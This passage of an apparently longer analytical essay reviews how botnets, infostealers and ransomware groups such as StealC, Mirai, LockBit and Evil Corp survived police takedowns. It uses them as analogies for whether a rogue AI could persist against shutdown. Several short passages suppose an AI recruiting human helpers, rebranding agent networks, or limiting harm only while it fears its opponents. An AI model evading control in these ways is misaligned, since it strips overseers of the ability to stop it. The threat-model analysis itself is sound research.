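StealC's developer sells customers the software to run their own operations instead of running one big network. According to IBM's *StealC you later*, a joint account by researchers at IBM and the security company Proofpoint, customers have been buying an installer for a control panel since January 2023 and putting it on a server. The panel lets them build their own copies of the malware, spread these however they like, and collect the stolen passwords on that server. They can also use it to install further malware on victims' computers, which in one unusual case led to LockBit ransomware.

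StealC has no central server to seize. LeMagIT's *Opération Endgame* reports that the security company ESET found 73 separate clusters of StealC activity. ESET reports that customers often pair StealC with Amadey, a loader by a different developer, whose seller has advertised it on criminal forums since October 2018.

Although the servers were scattered, they all ran the same control panel. The researchers found a flaw in it in early 2026, and police later used the flaw to search and seize StealC servers. A shared flaw also brought down Sality. IBM and Proofpoint say a StealC customer may have used the flaw in the panel to steal from other customers. The developers fixed it in February, so by June it may have worked only on servers whose owners had not installed the update.

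The June 2026 action was part of Operation Endgame, a police campaign led from Germany against malware that gives other criminals access to infected computers. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* counts 326 servers and 142 domains, while IBM counts 296 servers and 66 domains. IBM's figures very likely cover only StealC and Amadey, because the difference of 30 servers and 76 domains adds up to 106, exactly the combined number that police had taken down a few days earlier in their action against SocGholish, a loader linked to the Russian group Evil Corp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* gives a lower figure of nearly 200 servers, but counts only active command servers.

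Microsoft sued several alleged operators and customers at the same time. It had linked StealC and Amadey to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, and it cut criminals off from over 18,000 during the action, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). If those counts are comparable, Microsoft's part of the action ended criminals' access to about 13% of the infected computers.

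### Whether the November servers were new

Police acted against StealC again between 9 and 11 November 2026, dismantling 102 of its servers, according to Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*. StealC may have survived because the June raid missed these servers, or somebody may have rebuilt it on new ones.

The evidence suggests that StealC's operators rebuilt their network. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, calls it a "rebuilt network" and reports that investigators traced it to Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting provider, meaning a firm that rents servers to criminals and is slow to act on complaints or ignores them. Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*, citing the German federal police, also reports that the operators adapted their infrastructure after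 June and put it back into service. A substantial part of it ran at Virtualine, which police had shut down in late October.

Some of the 102 could still be leftovers, since the police have not published a list to compare them with. StealC's recovery also cannot be measured, because nobody has divided June's 296 servers between StealC and Amadey.

In October, *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the seller was back with a new product, Stadia RAT, which reuses older code. It is a remote access trojan (RAT), malware for controlling a victim's computer from a distance, and it also steals passwords. IBM and Proofpoint had predicted in June that the disruption would make StealC lose customers and damage its reputation. The seller may have wanted a new name for that reason, though he could also have planned the product before the raid.

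Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of the German federal police, told reporters that anyone who rebuilds after police action "leaves new leads that we will pursue." The new network's history partly supports this, since it lasted less than five months and its reliance on one host helped investigators find it. But Martin reports no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures in November, so the people who rebuilt the network are free to try again.

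### Operation Endgame's record since 2024

StealC is one of many programs that Operation Endgame has attacked. The campaign began on 28 and 29 May 2024, when agencies from seven countries acted against several malware families at once, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024). The table draws mainly on the operation's log. Europol gave the May 2024 server and domain counts at the time, and the November 2025 domain count comes from *Operation Endgame*, an analysis by Arete, a company that helps victims of cyberattacks.

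| Wave | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets and loaders | over 100 | over 2,000 | 4 |
| May 2025 | New malware and successors to the 2024 targets | about 300 | 650 | none reported (20 warrants) |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | none reported |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | none |

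These five waves removed about 2,000 servers and led to five arrests. For the whole campaign, Presse Augsburg reports totals of 17 types of malware, 47 arrest warrants and more than €270 million seized or frozen. The gap between warrants and arrests suggests that many suspects live where the police cannot reach them.

Operation Endgame has also targeted botnet customers. The operator of Smokeloader, a botnet used to sell access to victims' machines, kept a database of his buyers. Police seized it in 2024, used it to trace buyers, and detained five people the following spring. Some buyers had wanted access for ransomware, others for spying through webcams or mining cryptocurrency. Detaining buyers addresses the demand for access, which seizing a server does not, and though five is a small number, it might deter others.

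### Did infections fall?

Nobody seems to have published infection counts from before and after an Endgame wave. Comparing Microsoft's count of 140,000 computers in early May 2026 with the same count for two weeks in October would show fairly well what the June action had achieved. The police report servers, domains and recovered passwords, which measure their own work but are weak evidence of how many people criminals infected afterwards.

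Indirect evidence suggests that other malware took over much of the business. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks online threats, found that loaders as a group stayed "resilient" in 2025. Turnover among them was high after the 2024 wave, as Latrodectus expanded and newer loaders such as MintsLoader and CastleLoader rose. According to Endgame's own log, the May 2025 wave was aimed partly at successor groups that had emerged after the first takedowns. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* notes that some earlier targets, such as DanaBot, have resurfaced.

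LummaStealer, a rival of StealC, also recovered after police and Microsoft dismantled the core of its infrastructure in a separate action in May 2025. Infobae's *LummaStealer resurge tras su desmantelamiento* (2026) reports that its operators soon moved to other hosting companies, and that by February 2026 the security company Bitdefender saw it operating at large scale again. CastleLoader, which appeared in 2025, was delivering it to many of the victims.

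This suggests that customers who want stolen passwords find another seller fairly quickly. The takedowns may still have been useful, since criminals who have to change suppliers lose time and money, and infections might have grown much faster if the police had done nothing. In *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), Intel 471 similarly concludes that disrupting the firms that rent servers to criminals "reshapes the market, not the demand." Newcomers have replaced several of the dominant hosts.

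### Mirai and the code its authors gave away

Mirai infected cheap devices such as webcams and home routers, mostly by trying factory-default passwords. Three young Americans wrote Mirai and used the infected devices to flood targets with traffic in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. At the end of September 2016, as investigators and journalists were taking an interest, one of the three posted the source code on a hacker forum. He probably hoped that once many people had the code, having it would not incriminate him.

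Within weeks somebody else used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach for much of a day. Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in 2017. A court sentenced them to probation and community service, and they helped the FBI with other cases. Judged by arrests and convictions, the Mirai case was far more successful than the police actions against Emotet and StealC, but anyone could still download and modify the code.

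Nearly ten years after the publication, on 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Court documents describe all four as Mirai variants, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (2026). Together they had infected more than three million devices. The operators rented the botnets to other criminals. Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid 90,000, Kimwolf 25,000 and Mossad 1,000.

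The biggest attack came in November 2025, reached 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) puts it at nearly six times the size of the largest attack of 2024. Some victims reported losses and repair costs in the tens of thousands of dollars, and some received extortion demands. Reaching SB 53's $1 billion threshold would take 20,000 victims losing $50,000 each in a single incident.

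### Why the next botnet finds machines waiting

Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru in October 2025 and mainly targeted off-brand Android TV boxes. Home routers normally shield such devices from the internet, but Kimwolf reached them through residential proxy services, which relay customers' traffic through ordinary people's home connections. In January 2026 the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf was using. This slowed its spread somewhat, but several other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026).

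Private companies had been attacking these networks for months. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reports that Lumen, a network operator, blocked traffic to more than 550 of their command servers in four months. Each time, Kimwolf's operators set up new ones within a few hours.

Lumen's data also suggest one reason why botnet takedowns tend not to last. In September 2025, just after American authorities had dismantled a botnet called RapperBot, the number of machines contacting Aisuru's servers rose within days from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000 a day. After police seize a botnet's server, another operator can infect the webcams it controlled, because their bad passwords haven't changed. The takedown of RapperBot may therefore have helped Aisuru grow, though the timing doesn't prove a connection.

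The March 2026 operation was larger than anything Lumen could do alone. American investigators seized domains and virtual servers, Canadian and German police acted against alleged operators, and nearly two dozen technology companies helped. Pplware's *Europol ajudou EUA a desmantelar botnets que infetaram mais de 3 milhões* reports that Europol's PowerOff team, whose campaign against DDoS crime began in 2017, also took part. The botnets had attacked addresses belonging to the US Defense Department, whose investigators led the American side. Krebs on Security had identified a Canadian in his early twenties as a main operator of Kimwolf, which he denied, and reported that the other prime suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. The authorities announced no arrests at the time.

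Evidence about what followed is thin. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported in June, using material from the security company StormWall, that the operation had not improved the DDoS situation in Russia. StormWall sells protection against DDoS attacks and has an interest in the threat continuing, but the finding is plausible. Help Net Security gives a worldwide total of 47.1 million DDoS attacks for 2025. Even if the four botnets had issued all their attack commands that year, those would come to less than 1% of the total. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, but the botnets probably stood out much more for the size of their attacks than for the number. Removing them could therefore have ended the record-breaking attacks without much changing the number of ordinary ones.

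### What the police would have had to remove

Emotet's operators could rebuild because they were still free and their partner, TrickBot, had infected machines they could use. Arresting them would probably have worked, as it did with the man behind Kelihos, and striking TrickBot in the same week might at least have slowed them down. Arresting StealC's developer would stop the updates, but customers who already have the installer could still set it up on another server, and those who want something better could rent a competing product. Police would have to make the whole trade less attractive to buyers, which is a much larger job than shutting down one supplier.

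Arrests cannot withdraw Mirai's published code. Convicting its creators stopped them from committing more crimes, and arresting the people behind Kimwolf may do the same, but anyone with some skill can still build a botnet from the code. The remaining options are to secure the devices or block the routes by which botnets reach them. Synthient's disclosure shows that such measures help a little, though most people will never update a cheap TV box.

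Police drew up Endgame's list of 17 types of malware before anyone knew which would return, so it gives a rough idea of how often malware comes back. At least two of the 17, StealC and DanaBot, have done so, or about 12%. The true share is probably higher, because nobody checks all 17 systematically, the recent targets have had little time to return, and a seller who reappears under a new name may not be counted. The figure would also miss a case like Mirai's, where the people who revive the code have no connection to those who wrote it.

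Published model weights would resemble Mirai's code more than Emotet's servers in this respect. Segerie's second premise was that nobody could delete every copy of such weights, and ten years of Mirai variants make that easy to believe. But those variants all needed a large supply of badly protected devices, which, along with the code, let each new botnet grow so quickly.

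## LockBit: a ransomware group after the seizure of its servers

A ransomware group depends more on people than a botnet does. Someone has to break into each victim's network, steal the files and negotiate the ransom, and most of the people who did this for LockBit were outsiders working for a share of the ransom. When police from ten countries took over LockBit's servers in February 2024, they also tried to scare these outsiders off. LockBit was still naming new victims in September 2026, but by then it accounted for only a small part of the ransomware trade, which was setting records.

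### How the business works

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and U.K. Disrupt LockBit Ransomware Variant* describes an arrangement that is typical of ransomware-as-a-service. An attack goes roughly like this:

1. An affiliate gets into a company's network, either by hacking it or by buying stolen login details from an access broker, a criminal who specializes in selling them.
2. The affiliate logs in to a control panel run by LockBit's core developers and uses it to prepare the ransomware for that victim.
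3. The affiliate copies the victim's files and then encrypts the originals.
4. The ransom note makes two threats. A victim who refuses to pay gets no key to unlock the files, and LockBit publishes the stolen copies on its leak site, a public web page listing victims who haven't paid.
5. If the victim pays, the affiliate usually keeps 80% and the core takes 20%, according to the indictment summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*.

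Most counts of ransomware attacks come from leak sites, which the ransomware groups write themselves. These counts miss victims who paid quickly and include victims the groups made up or copied from elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026) reports 1,122 claimed attacks for that month, 74 of which victims had so far confirmed. Many real victims keep quiet, so the true number is probably well above 74, but nobody knows by how much.

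### LockBit at its height

LockBit appeared at the end of 2019 under the name "ABCD" (Riehle, 2024, *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted*). According to the UK government, it was responsible for 25% of ransomware attacks worldwide by 2023. American prosecutors allege that Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian from Voronezh, developed and ran it from the start, though no court has tried him. Prosecutors also say the group attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and took at least $500 million in ransoms, $100 million of which went to Khoroshev. One victim received a demand for $200 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

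Three months earlier the same department had put the ransoms at just over $120 million. The higher figure presumably reflects what investigators found on the seized servers, which suggests that outsiders can badly underestimate a criminal group's income.

The servers also showed that many LockBit affiliates earned nothing. *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, a statement by the National Crime Agency, which led the operation in Britain, counts 194 affiliates up to February 2024. Of these, 75 never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 negotiated but apparently never received a payment. At most 80 affiliates, or about 41%, made any money. Losing a few dozen capable people could therefore put a group like this in serious trouble, even if its software still worked.

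Prosecutors began charging LockBit members in November 2022, so the group survived at least 15 months of pursuit by capable opponents before it lost its servers.

### Operation Cronos

The police operation, called Cronos, became public on 20 February 2024. Its technical side resembled the action against Emotet. After infiltrating LockBit's network, investigators took down 34 servers in eight countries, closed 14,000 accounts and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. French police had two suspects arrested in Poland and Ukraine, according to the Australian Federal Police's *International police operation takes down world’s most harmful ransomware criminals*. By May the National Crime Agency and its partners held over 2,500 decryption keys that they could offer victims.

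Criminal groups can replace servers fairly easily, as Emotet's operators did within a year, but they take longer to rebuild trust. Affiliates have to believe that the core group will pay them what it owes and keep their identities secret. Victims pay only if they expect the group to send a working key and delete the stolen files. According to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026), police deliberately targeted both kinds of trust. They kept LockBit's leak site online and used it to expose the affiliates and the group's broken promises.

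LockBit promised to delete stolen data after victims paid, but the National Crime Agency found that it had not routinely done so, and that some victims had paid for decryption software that didn't work. In December 2022, after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital, the group apologized, handed over the decryption key for free and announced that it had expelled the affiliate. But the affiliate stayed until the servers were seized, built another 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

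In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia publicly identified Khoroshev and sanctioned him. He had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity, and the American government now offered up to the same amount for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The sanctions gave victims a legal reason not to pay, since money sent to LockBit might reach a sanctioned person. Prosecutors also alleged that after the seizure he had contacted the police and offered his services in exchange for his competitors' identities. This allegation gave affiliates good reason to worry that he might inform on them too.

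The National Crime Agency reported that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that monthly attacks in the UK were down by 73%. The first comparison overstates the fall, because the 194 include people who joined but never built an attack. From the 148 who did, the drop is about 53%, which is still large. The agency was judging its own work, but later figures broadly support its assessment.

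Copies of one AI model might cooperate without pay or promises, so police would have less trust to destroy. But Wijk imagined that a rogue AI would recruit people to buy GPUs and take deliveries. Those people would face much the same risks as LockBit's affiliates, and police could probably frighten them in the same way.

### The relaunches

An analyst at the security company Emsisoft told the news agency AFP that Cronos "likely spells the end of LockBit as a brand", according to Briefly's *'World's most harmful'*. LockBit had a new leak site within a week. LockBit's administrator wrote that the police had probably got in through a known flaw in his web software, which he had been too lazy to update.

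A third phase of Cronos brought four more arrests and sanctions on an affiliate with strong links to Evil Corp, according to Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut*. In the spring of 2025, somebody broke into the new control panel and leaked its data. That September, the group launched LockBit 5.0 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. Earlier affiliates had paid thousands to join, so the low price may mean LockBit was struggling to recruit.

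The table compares LockBit's activity before and after the seizure. The first row is based on the National Crime Agency's analysis of the group's servers. The other rows are counts of the group's public claims, taken from LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* (2026), Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) and RansomLook's *Lockbit5*.

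| Period | LockBit's activity | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to February 2024 | over 7,000 attacks built; at least 2,110 victims in negotiations | National Crime Agency |
| December 2025 | over 110 victims claimed, 48 of them new | LeMagIT |
| January to March 2026 | 163 victims claimed | Check Point Research |
| Two weeks in June 2026 | 59 victims claimed | IntelFusions |
| 30 days to 22 August 2026 | 18 victims claimed | RansomLook |

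The December claims show how a group can exaggerate its recovery. LeMagIT traced nearly 40 of them to organizations that had already appeared in the leaked data of 2025, and others to victims that rival groups had listed first. At least one of the new claims was real, because the company that supplies school meals in Milan had confirmed a break-in. But LeMagIT examined files stolen from about 20 new victims, and those it could date came from attacks spread from August to November. LockBit had apparently carried out a modest number of attacks over several months and announced them all at once.

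Check Point confirmed a comeback in the first quarter of 2026, when LockBit ranked fourth in the world, but cautioned that some reports might be recycled or fictional. However, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), LockBit posted fewer victims in each successive quarter and fell out of the top ten in the third. Before Cronos, it accounted for 20–30% of all leak-site postings. Its 18 claims in the 30 days to 22 August were about 2% of the 1,042 that Check Point counted across all groups that month, although the two trackers count slightly differently.

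Operation Cronos probably caused much of LockBit's decline. LockBit's rivals were growing, so a general decline in ransomware doesn't explain it. Researchers suggest that affiliates who left after Cronos formed new partnerships and didn't want to come back. The operation has not eradicated LockBit in nearly three years, but it has done rather well at keeping the group small.

### Where the people go when a brand closes

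Most of the affiliates who left LockBit seem to have continued in ransomware elsewhere, as members of other groups had before them. Conti, the highest-earning group of 2021, publicly backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and someone responded by leaking its internal chats. Conti closed within months, and its members moved to Black Basta, Royal and several other groups. Check Point identifies the operator of Devman, a brand active until early 2026, as a former affiliate of both Conti and Black Basta. Both of those groups had closed by the time Interpol added him to its wanted list in January 2026.

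ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, had a similar ancestry. The group DarkSide shut down in May 2021, its successor BlackMatter ran from July to November, and ALPHV appeared that November. The FBI linked many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers to DarkSide. It seized ALPHV's sites in December 2023, but the group resumed operations within days. In March 2024 ALPHV collected a $22 million ransom, apparently kept the affiliate's share, put up a fake police seizure notice and vanished. The affiliate took the stolen data to another group, RansomHub, which tried to extort the same victim again.

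The founder of The Gentlemen shows how much a person can carry from one ransomware group to the next. Check Point reports that he worked with Embargo, LockBit and Medusa before joining Qilin, which he left in a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. His new group started with access to about 14,700 already compromised firewall devices. It claimed 38 victims within weeks of its launch and ranked third in the world by the first quarter of 2026. Some successors are harder to trace. Infosecurity Magazine's *SafePay Has Compromised 600 Critical Infrastructure Victims Worldwide* (2026) reports that SafePay, the subject of a warning from American, British and German agencies, may be a rebrand of LockBit, ALPHV and a third group.

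### How long a brand lasts

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that the average ransomware strain stayed active for 265 days in 2020, 153 in 2021 and 70 in 2022. Newer averages are hard to find, but Check Point's quarterly counts, reported by Help Net Security, allow a rough estimate.

In the second quarter of 2026, 91 ransomware brands claimed at least one victim. In the third, 117 did, including 51 that had claimed none in the second. The other 66 were active in both quarters, so 25 of the original 91, or about 27%, claimed no victims in the third. If every brand had that same 27% chance of becoming inactive each quarter, the share still active after *n* quarters would be 0.73ⁿ, and half would be inactive after about six and a half months.

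A constant risk is only a crude assumption. Of the 51 brands, 42 were new, so the other nine had presumably gone silent and come back. Older brands also seem to last longer than new ones. LockBit is seven years old, whereas a newcomer called Orova listed 35 victims in August and two in September.

Ransomware brands can be short-lived while the people behind them keep working, because a name is easy to replace and can become a burden. Sanctions make victims afraid to pay a named group, police concentrate on the top-ranked groups, and affiliates remember who cheated them. Skills, contacts and stolen access all remain useful under another name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026) quotes researchers who therefore call the latest arrivals "newly observed brands" rather than new actors. One of these brands, N0n, first appeared in September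 2026 and claimed more victims in November than any other.

Forecasters will conclude that ransomware groups are fragile if they count brands, and nearly the opposite if they follow the people. A rogue AI's weights would be the closest equivalent to the people, so if police shut down a network of AI agents and another appeared a month later under a different name, it would matter a great deal whether both ran the same model.

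### What victims pay and what attacks cost

Victims paid about $820 million in ransoms in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. This was 8% less than in 2024 and about a third less than the record of roughly $1.25 billion in 2023. These totals tend to rise later as Chainalysis identifies more of the criminals' accounts. Its first estimate for 2024 was about $814 million, and the 8% fall implies it has since raised that to around $890 million.

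Total ransom payments fell by about 8% in 2025 even though police did not reduce the number of attacks. Claimed attacks rose by about 50%, so the criminals received roughly 39% less per claimed attack (0.92 / 1.5 ≈ 0.61). Only 28% of victims paid, the lowest rate Chainalysis has recorded. Better backups probably explain part of this, and the evidence from Cronos that paying does not get data deleted might also have contributed.

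The ransom is usually a small part of the damage. In May 2021 DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut its pipeline down for about five days, and filling stations in several states ran dry. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, and the FBI later recovered roughly half of it. There seems to be no authoritative total for the wider cost.

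The damage from the attack on Change Healthcare is much better known. This American company passes bills and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024, an ALPHV affiliate used a stolen password to get into its network through a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. Pharmacies struggled to process prescriptions, and many clinics received no insurance payments for weeks. The attackers also took data on about 190 million people. UnitedHealth, which owns the company, paid the $22 million ransom and said the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in total in 2024, about 140 times the ransom.

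That is three times SB 53's $1 billion, from a single incident. Lawyers could argue over whether lost revenue and recovery costs count as property damage, but in dollar terms ALPHV crossed the lower threshold. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover came close, with losses of more than $890 million according to Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware*. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost to the wider economy at £1.9 billion.

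These cases are evidence against a strong version of the claim that catastrophic harm takes much more than persistence. ALPHV did $3.1 billion of damage without extraordinary skill, by attacking a poorly protected company on which a whole industry depended. It was still operating because the FBI's action two months earlier had failed to shut it down.

Prosecutors say LockBit caused billions of dollars in broader losses, spread over more than 2,500 victims. If the total were $2.5 billion (an invented figure), the average would be about $1 million per victim. None of the groups has caused anything like a loss of human control over the world's future.

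### Deaths in hospitals

SB 53's other measure is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Ransomware can kill when a hospital loses its records, laboratory results or monitoring systems, but an individual death is hard to attribute because many hospital patients are already very ill. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. It then compared the attacked hospitals with others over the same period.

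Hospitals treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack because they turned people away. The patients who still came in may have been sicker than usual, so a simple comparison of death rates would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. About 4 in 100 of these Medicare patients died during their stay, compared with about 3 in 100 in normal times.

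From this they estimated that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The estimate leaves out younger patients and anyone harmed because an ambulance had to drive further. It also rests on a fairly small number of deaths, so an unusual few weeks at some hospitals could shift it noticeably. The true total is probably higher, though it would be spread over many attacks.

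On these figures, an attack would have to affect more than 5,000 admitted Medicare patients at once to cause over 50 extra deaths among them. Very few attacks could do that. The May 2024 attack on Ascension, a chain of about 140 hospitals, might have come close, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of deaths there. The threshold also includes serious injuries, which the study did not measure. So a ransomware attack may already have crossed the threshold without anyone being able to show it.

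### Do they hold back?

Ransomware groups might do less harm than they could because they fear the response. The best evidence is what followed the attack on Colonial Pipeline. Within days DarkSide, the group responsible, said that it only wanted money and would check its affiliates' targets in future. It soon told affiliates that it had lost its servers and funds and was closing under American pressure, though it may have used that as an excuse to keep their money. Major criminal forums banned ransomware advertisements. Two other groups, REvil and Avaddon, announced that affiliates could no longer attack hospitals, schools or governments. When BlackMatter opened in July, it promised to leave hospitals, power plants and pipelines alone.

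In practice, the groups showed little restraint. About two weeks after announcing its new rules, REvil attacked JBS, the world's largest meat company, and in July it hit up to 1,500 businesses through the software firm Kaseya. BlackMatter attacked an Iowa grain cooperative in September and disputed that the cooperative counted as critical infrastructure.

A group's core also has limited control over its affiliates, and may not try very hard to exercise it. LockBit claimed to forbid attacks on Russian victims, but prosecutors found some Russian victims anyway. The affiliate that attacked a children's hospital kept working with the group. In September 2026, LockBit listed a Dutch family doctors' practice among its victims, though the practice had not confirmed a break-in.

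Criminals seem more consistent about avoiding countries that pursue them. Americans made up over half of LockBit's victims before Operation Cronos but only 21% in the first quarter of 2026. Check Point thinks the group may be avoiding American police, or may have attracted affiliates from other places. Across the ransomware trade, Check Point attributes most choices of victim to opportunity.

Fear of a police response also stops restraining a group once the police have acted. When the FBI seized its sites in December 2023, ALPHV lifted its ban on attacking hospitals and told affiliates they could hit almost anything outside Russia and its neighbours. American agencies later reported that healthcare had been its most common target since then, and in February the group attacked Change Healthcare. ALPHV might have attacked the company anyway, but the seizure had removed one of its reasons to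 hold back.

The groups' record of harm is therefore a poor guide to what they could have done. They wanted money, and a group that killed hundreds of people or cut off a country's electricity would find it harder to collect and spend a ransom. An AI agent that mainly wanted to survive might have similar reasons to limit the harm it did, at least while its opponents could still hurt it. An agent that had other aims or no longer feared its opponents would have fewer reasons to hold back.

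## Evil Corp and al-Qaeda: organizations that survive while their leaders are hunted

American prosecutors have named the alleged heads of LockBit, GameOver Zeus and Evil Corp, and none of the three has stood trial. As far as anyone knows, they live in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Al-Qaeda's leaders had no protector as strong as Russia. The United States killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 and Ayman al-Zawahiri in 2022, but al-Qaeda is still operating.

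### GameOver Zeus and its accused author

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet that appeared around September 2011. It recorded bank logins, which its operators used to wire money out of victims' accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimates that the botnet infected 500,000 to 1 million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. The botnet also spread CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program. By one estimate, CryptoLocker's victims paid more than $27 million in its first two months.

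In June 2014, agencies from more than ten countries, helped by CrowdStrike and other companies, took the botnet away from its operators. The defenders corrupted the machines' peer lists, as CrowdStrike later did with Sality, and a court in Pittsburgh let the FBI redirect the machines to substitute servers. The defenders also had to deal with a fallback in which a machine that lost its peers computed 1,000 domain names a week and looked for orders there, much as Conficker did.

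GameOver Zeus and Sality were botnets with similar designs and similar numbers of machines, but GameOver Zeus lasted less than three years and Sality lasted 23. A major reason is probably that the authorities wanted GameOver Zeus gone more, because its operators stole several hundred times as much as Sality's operator is known to have taken.

Prosecutors also unsealed a 14-count indictment against Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old from Anapa, Russia, as an administrator of the botnet, but nobody arrested him. Within six weeks researchers found a stripped-down version of the malware that relied only on computed domain names, though its botnet never approached the size of the original. The U.S. government later offered up to $3 million for information leading to Bogachev's arrest or conviction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive*.

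IBTimes UK's *World's most wanted hacker Evgeniy Bogachev fuelled Kremlin's espionage efforts* reported that Bogachev was living openly in Anapa, with a large seafront apartment, luxury cars and a yacht. It also reported that somebody had searched infected networks in Turkey and Ukraine for phrases such as "arms delivery" and "top secret". If Russian intelligence was getting material from the botnet, it had a reason to protect him. But Russia leaves many cybercriminals alone as long as they rob foreigners, so he may not have needed to help Russian intelligence to be left alone.

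### Evil Corp's changes of name

That same month, June 2014, some of Bogachev's associates put banking malware called Dridex into operation. One of them was Maksim Yakubets, who had worked with Bogachev since at least 2009. *Evil Corp* (2024), a history that Britain's National Crime Agency published with American and Australian police, traces the group of that name to him. His father, brother and two cousins were also in the group, which worked from offices in Moscow that included two cafés. The agency thinks the group's skill at laundering money mattered even more than its technical ability.

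Police attacked Evil Corp's Dridex malware in October 2015, but it recovered. By December 2019, Evil Corp had used it to steal more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp, the Russia-Based Cybercriminal Group Behind Dridex Malware*. Kharon's *Russian ‘Evil Corp’ Sanctioned by U.S., Two Members Charged* notes that many victims were small and medium-sized businesses, whose bank accounts have less legal protection than consumers' accounts.

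That month the Treasury sanctioned the group, prosecutors charged Yakubets and his associate Igor Turashev, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's capture or conviction. Evil Corp had been moving into ransomware since 2017, and ransomware makes money only when victims pay. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* explains that the sanctions effectively made it illegal for American organizations to pay. They would have mattered little if the group had only emptied bank accounts, which doesn't require the victim's consent.

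The group therefore had to hide that it was Evil Corp. It dropped Dridex and in mid-2020 began using a new ransomware program, WastedLocker, which researchers soon traced to it. In October 2020 the Treasury warned companies about the legal risk of handling ransom payments. Mandiant's *To HADES and Back* (2022) describes how WastedLocker then disappeared and several closely related programs replaced it in quick succession. The National Crime Agency lists them as Hades, Phoenix Locker, PayloadBIN and Macaw. The group used five ransomware names in 2020 and 2021, after using mainly one in the two and a half years before the sanctions.

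The disguise worked at least once, when an attack with Phoenix Locker brought in $40 million, then the largest known ransom payment. Press reports identified the victim as the American insurer CNA, which said its attackers were not on any sanctions list.

By 2022 some members of Evil Corp had become affiliates of LockBit. Mandiant suggests that this let them blend in with other affiliates and avoid writing new ransomware. In return, LockBit took its usual 20% of each ransom. The arrangement became riskier in May 2024, when LockBit's alleged leader came under sanctions too. That October, the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) named Yakubets's deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, as a LockBit affiliate and announced British sanctions on 16 members of Evil Corp.

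According to the agency's history, the 2019 measures also caused mistrust and paranoia. Members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements, and many of the original members are thought to have moved on. The agency helped bring in those measures, so it may overstate their effect, especially since Turashev had begun to split from Yakubets months earlier. Still, nobody seems to regard Evil Corp as a leading group any more. It extorted at least $300 million in over a decade, less than a third of what SB 53 requires from a single incident.

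### The action against SocGholish

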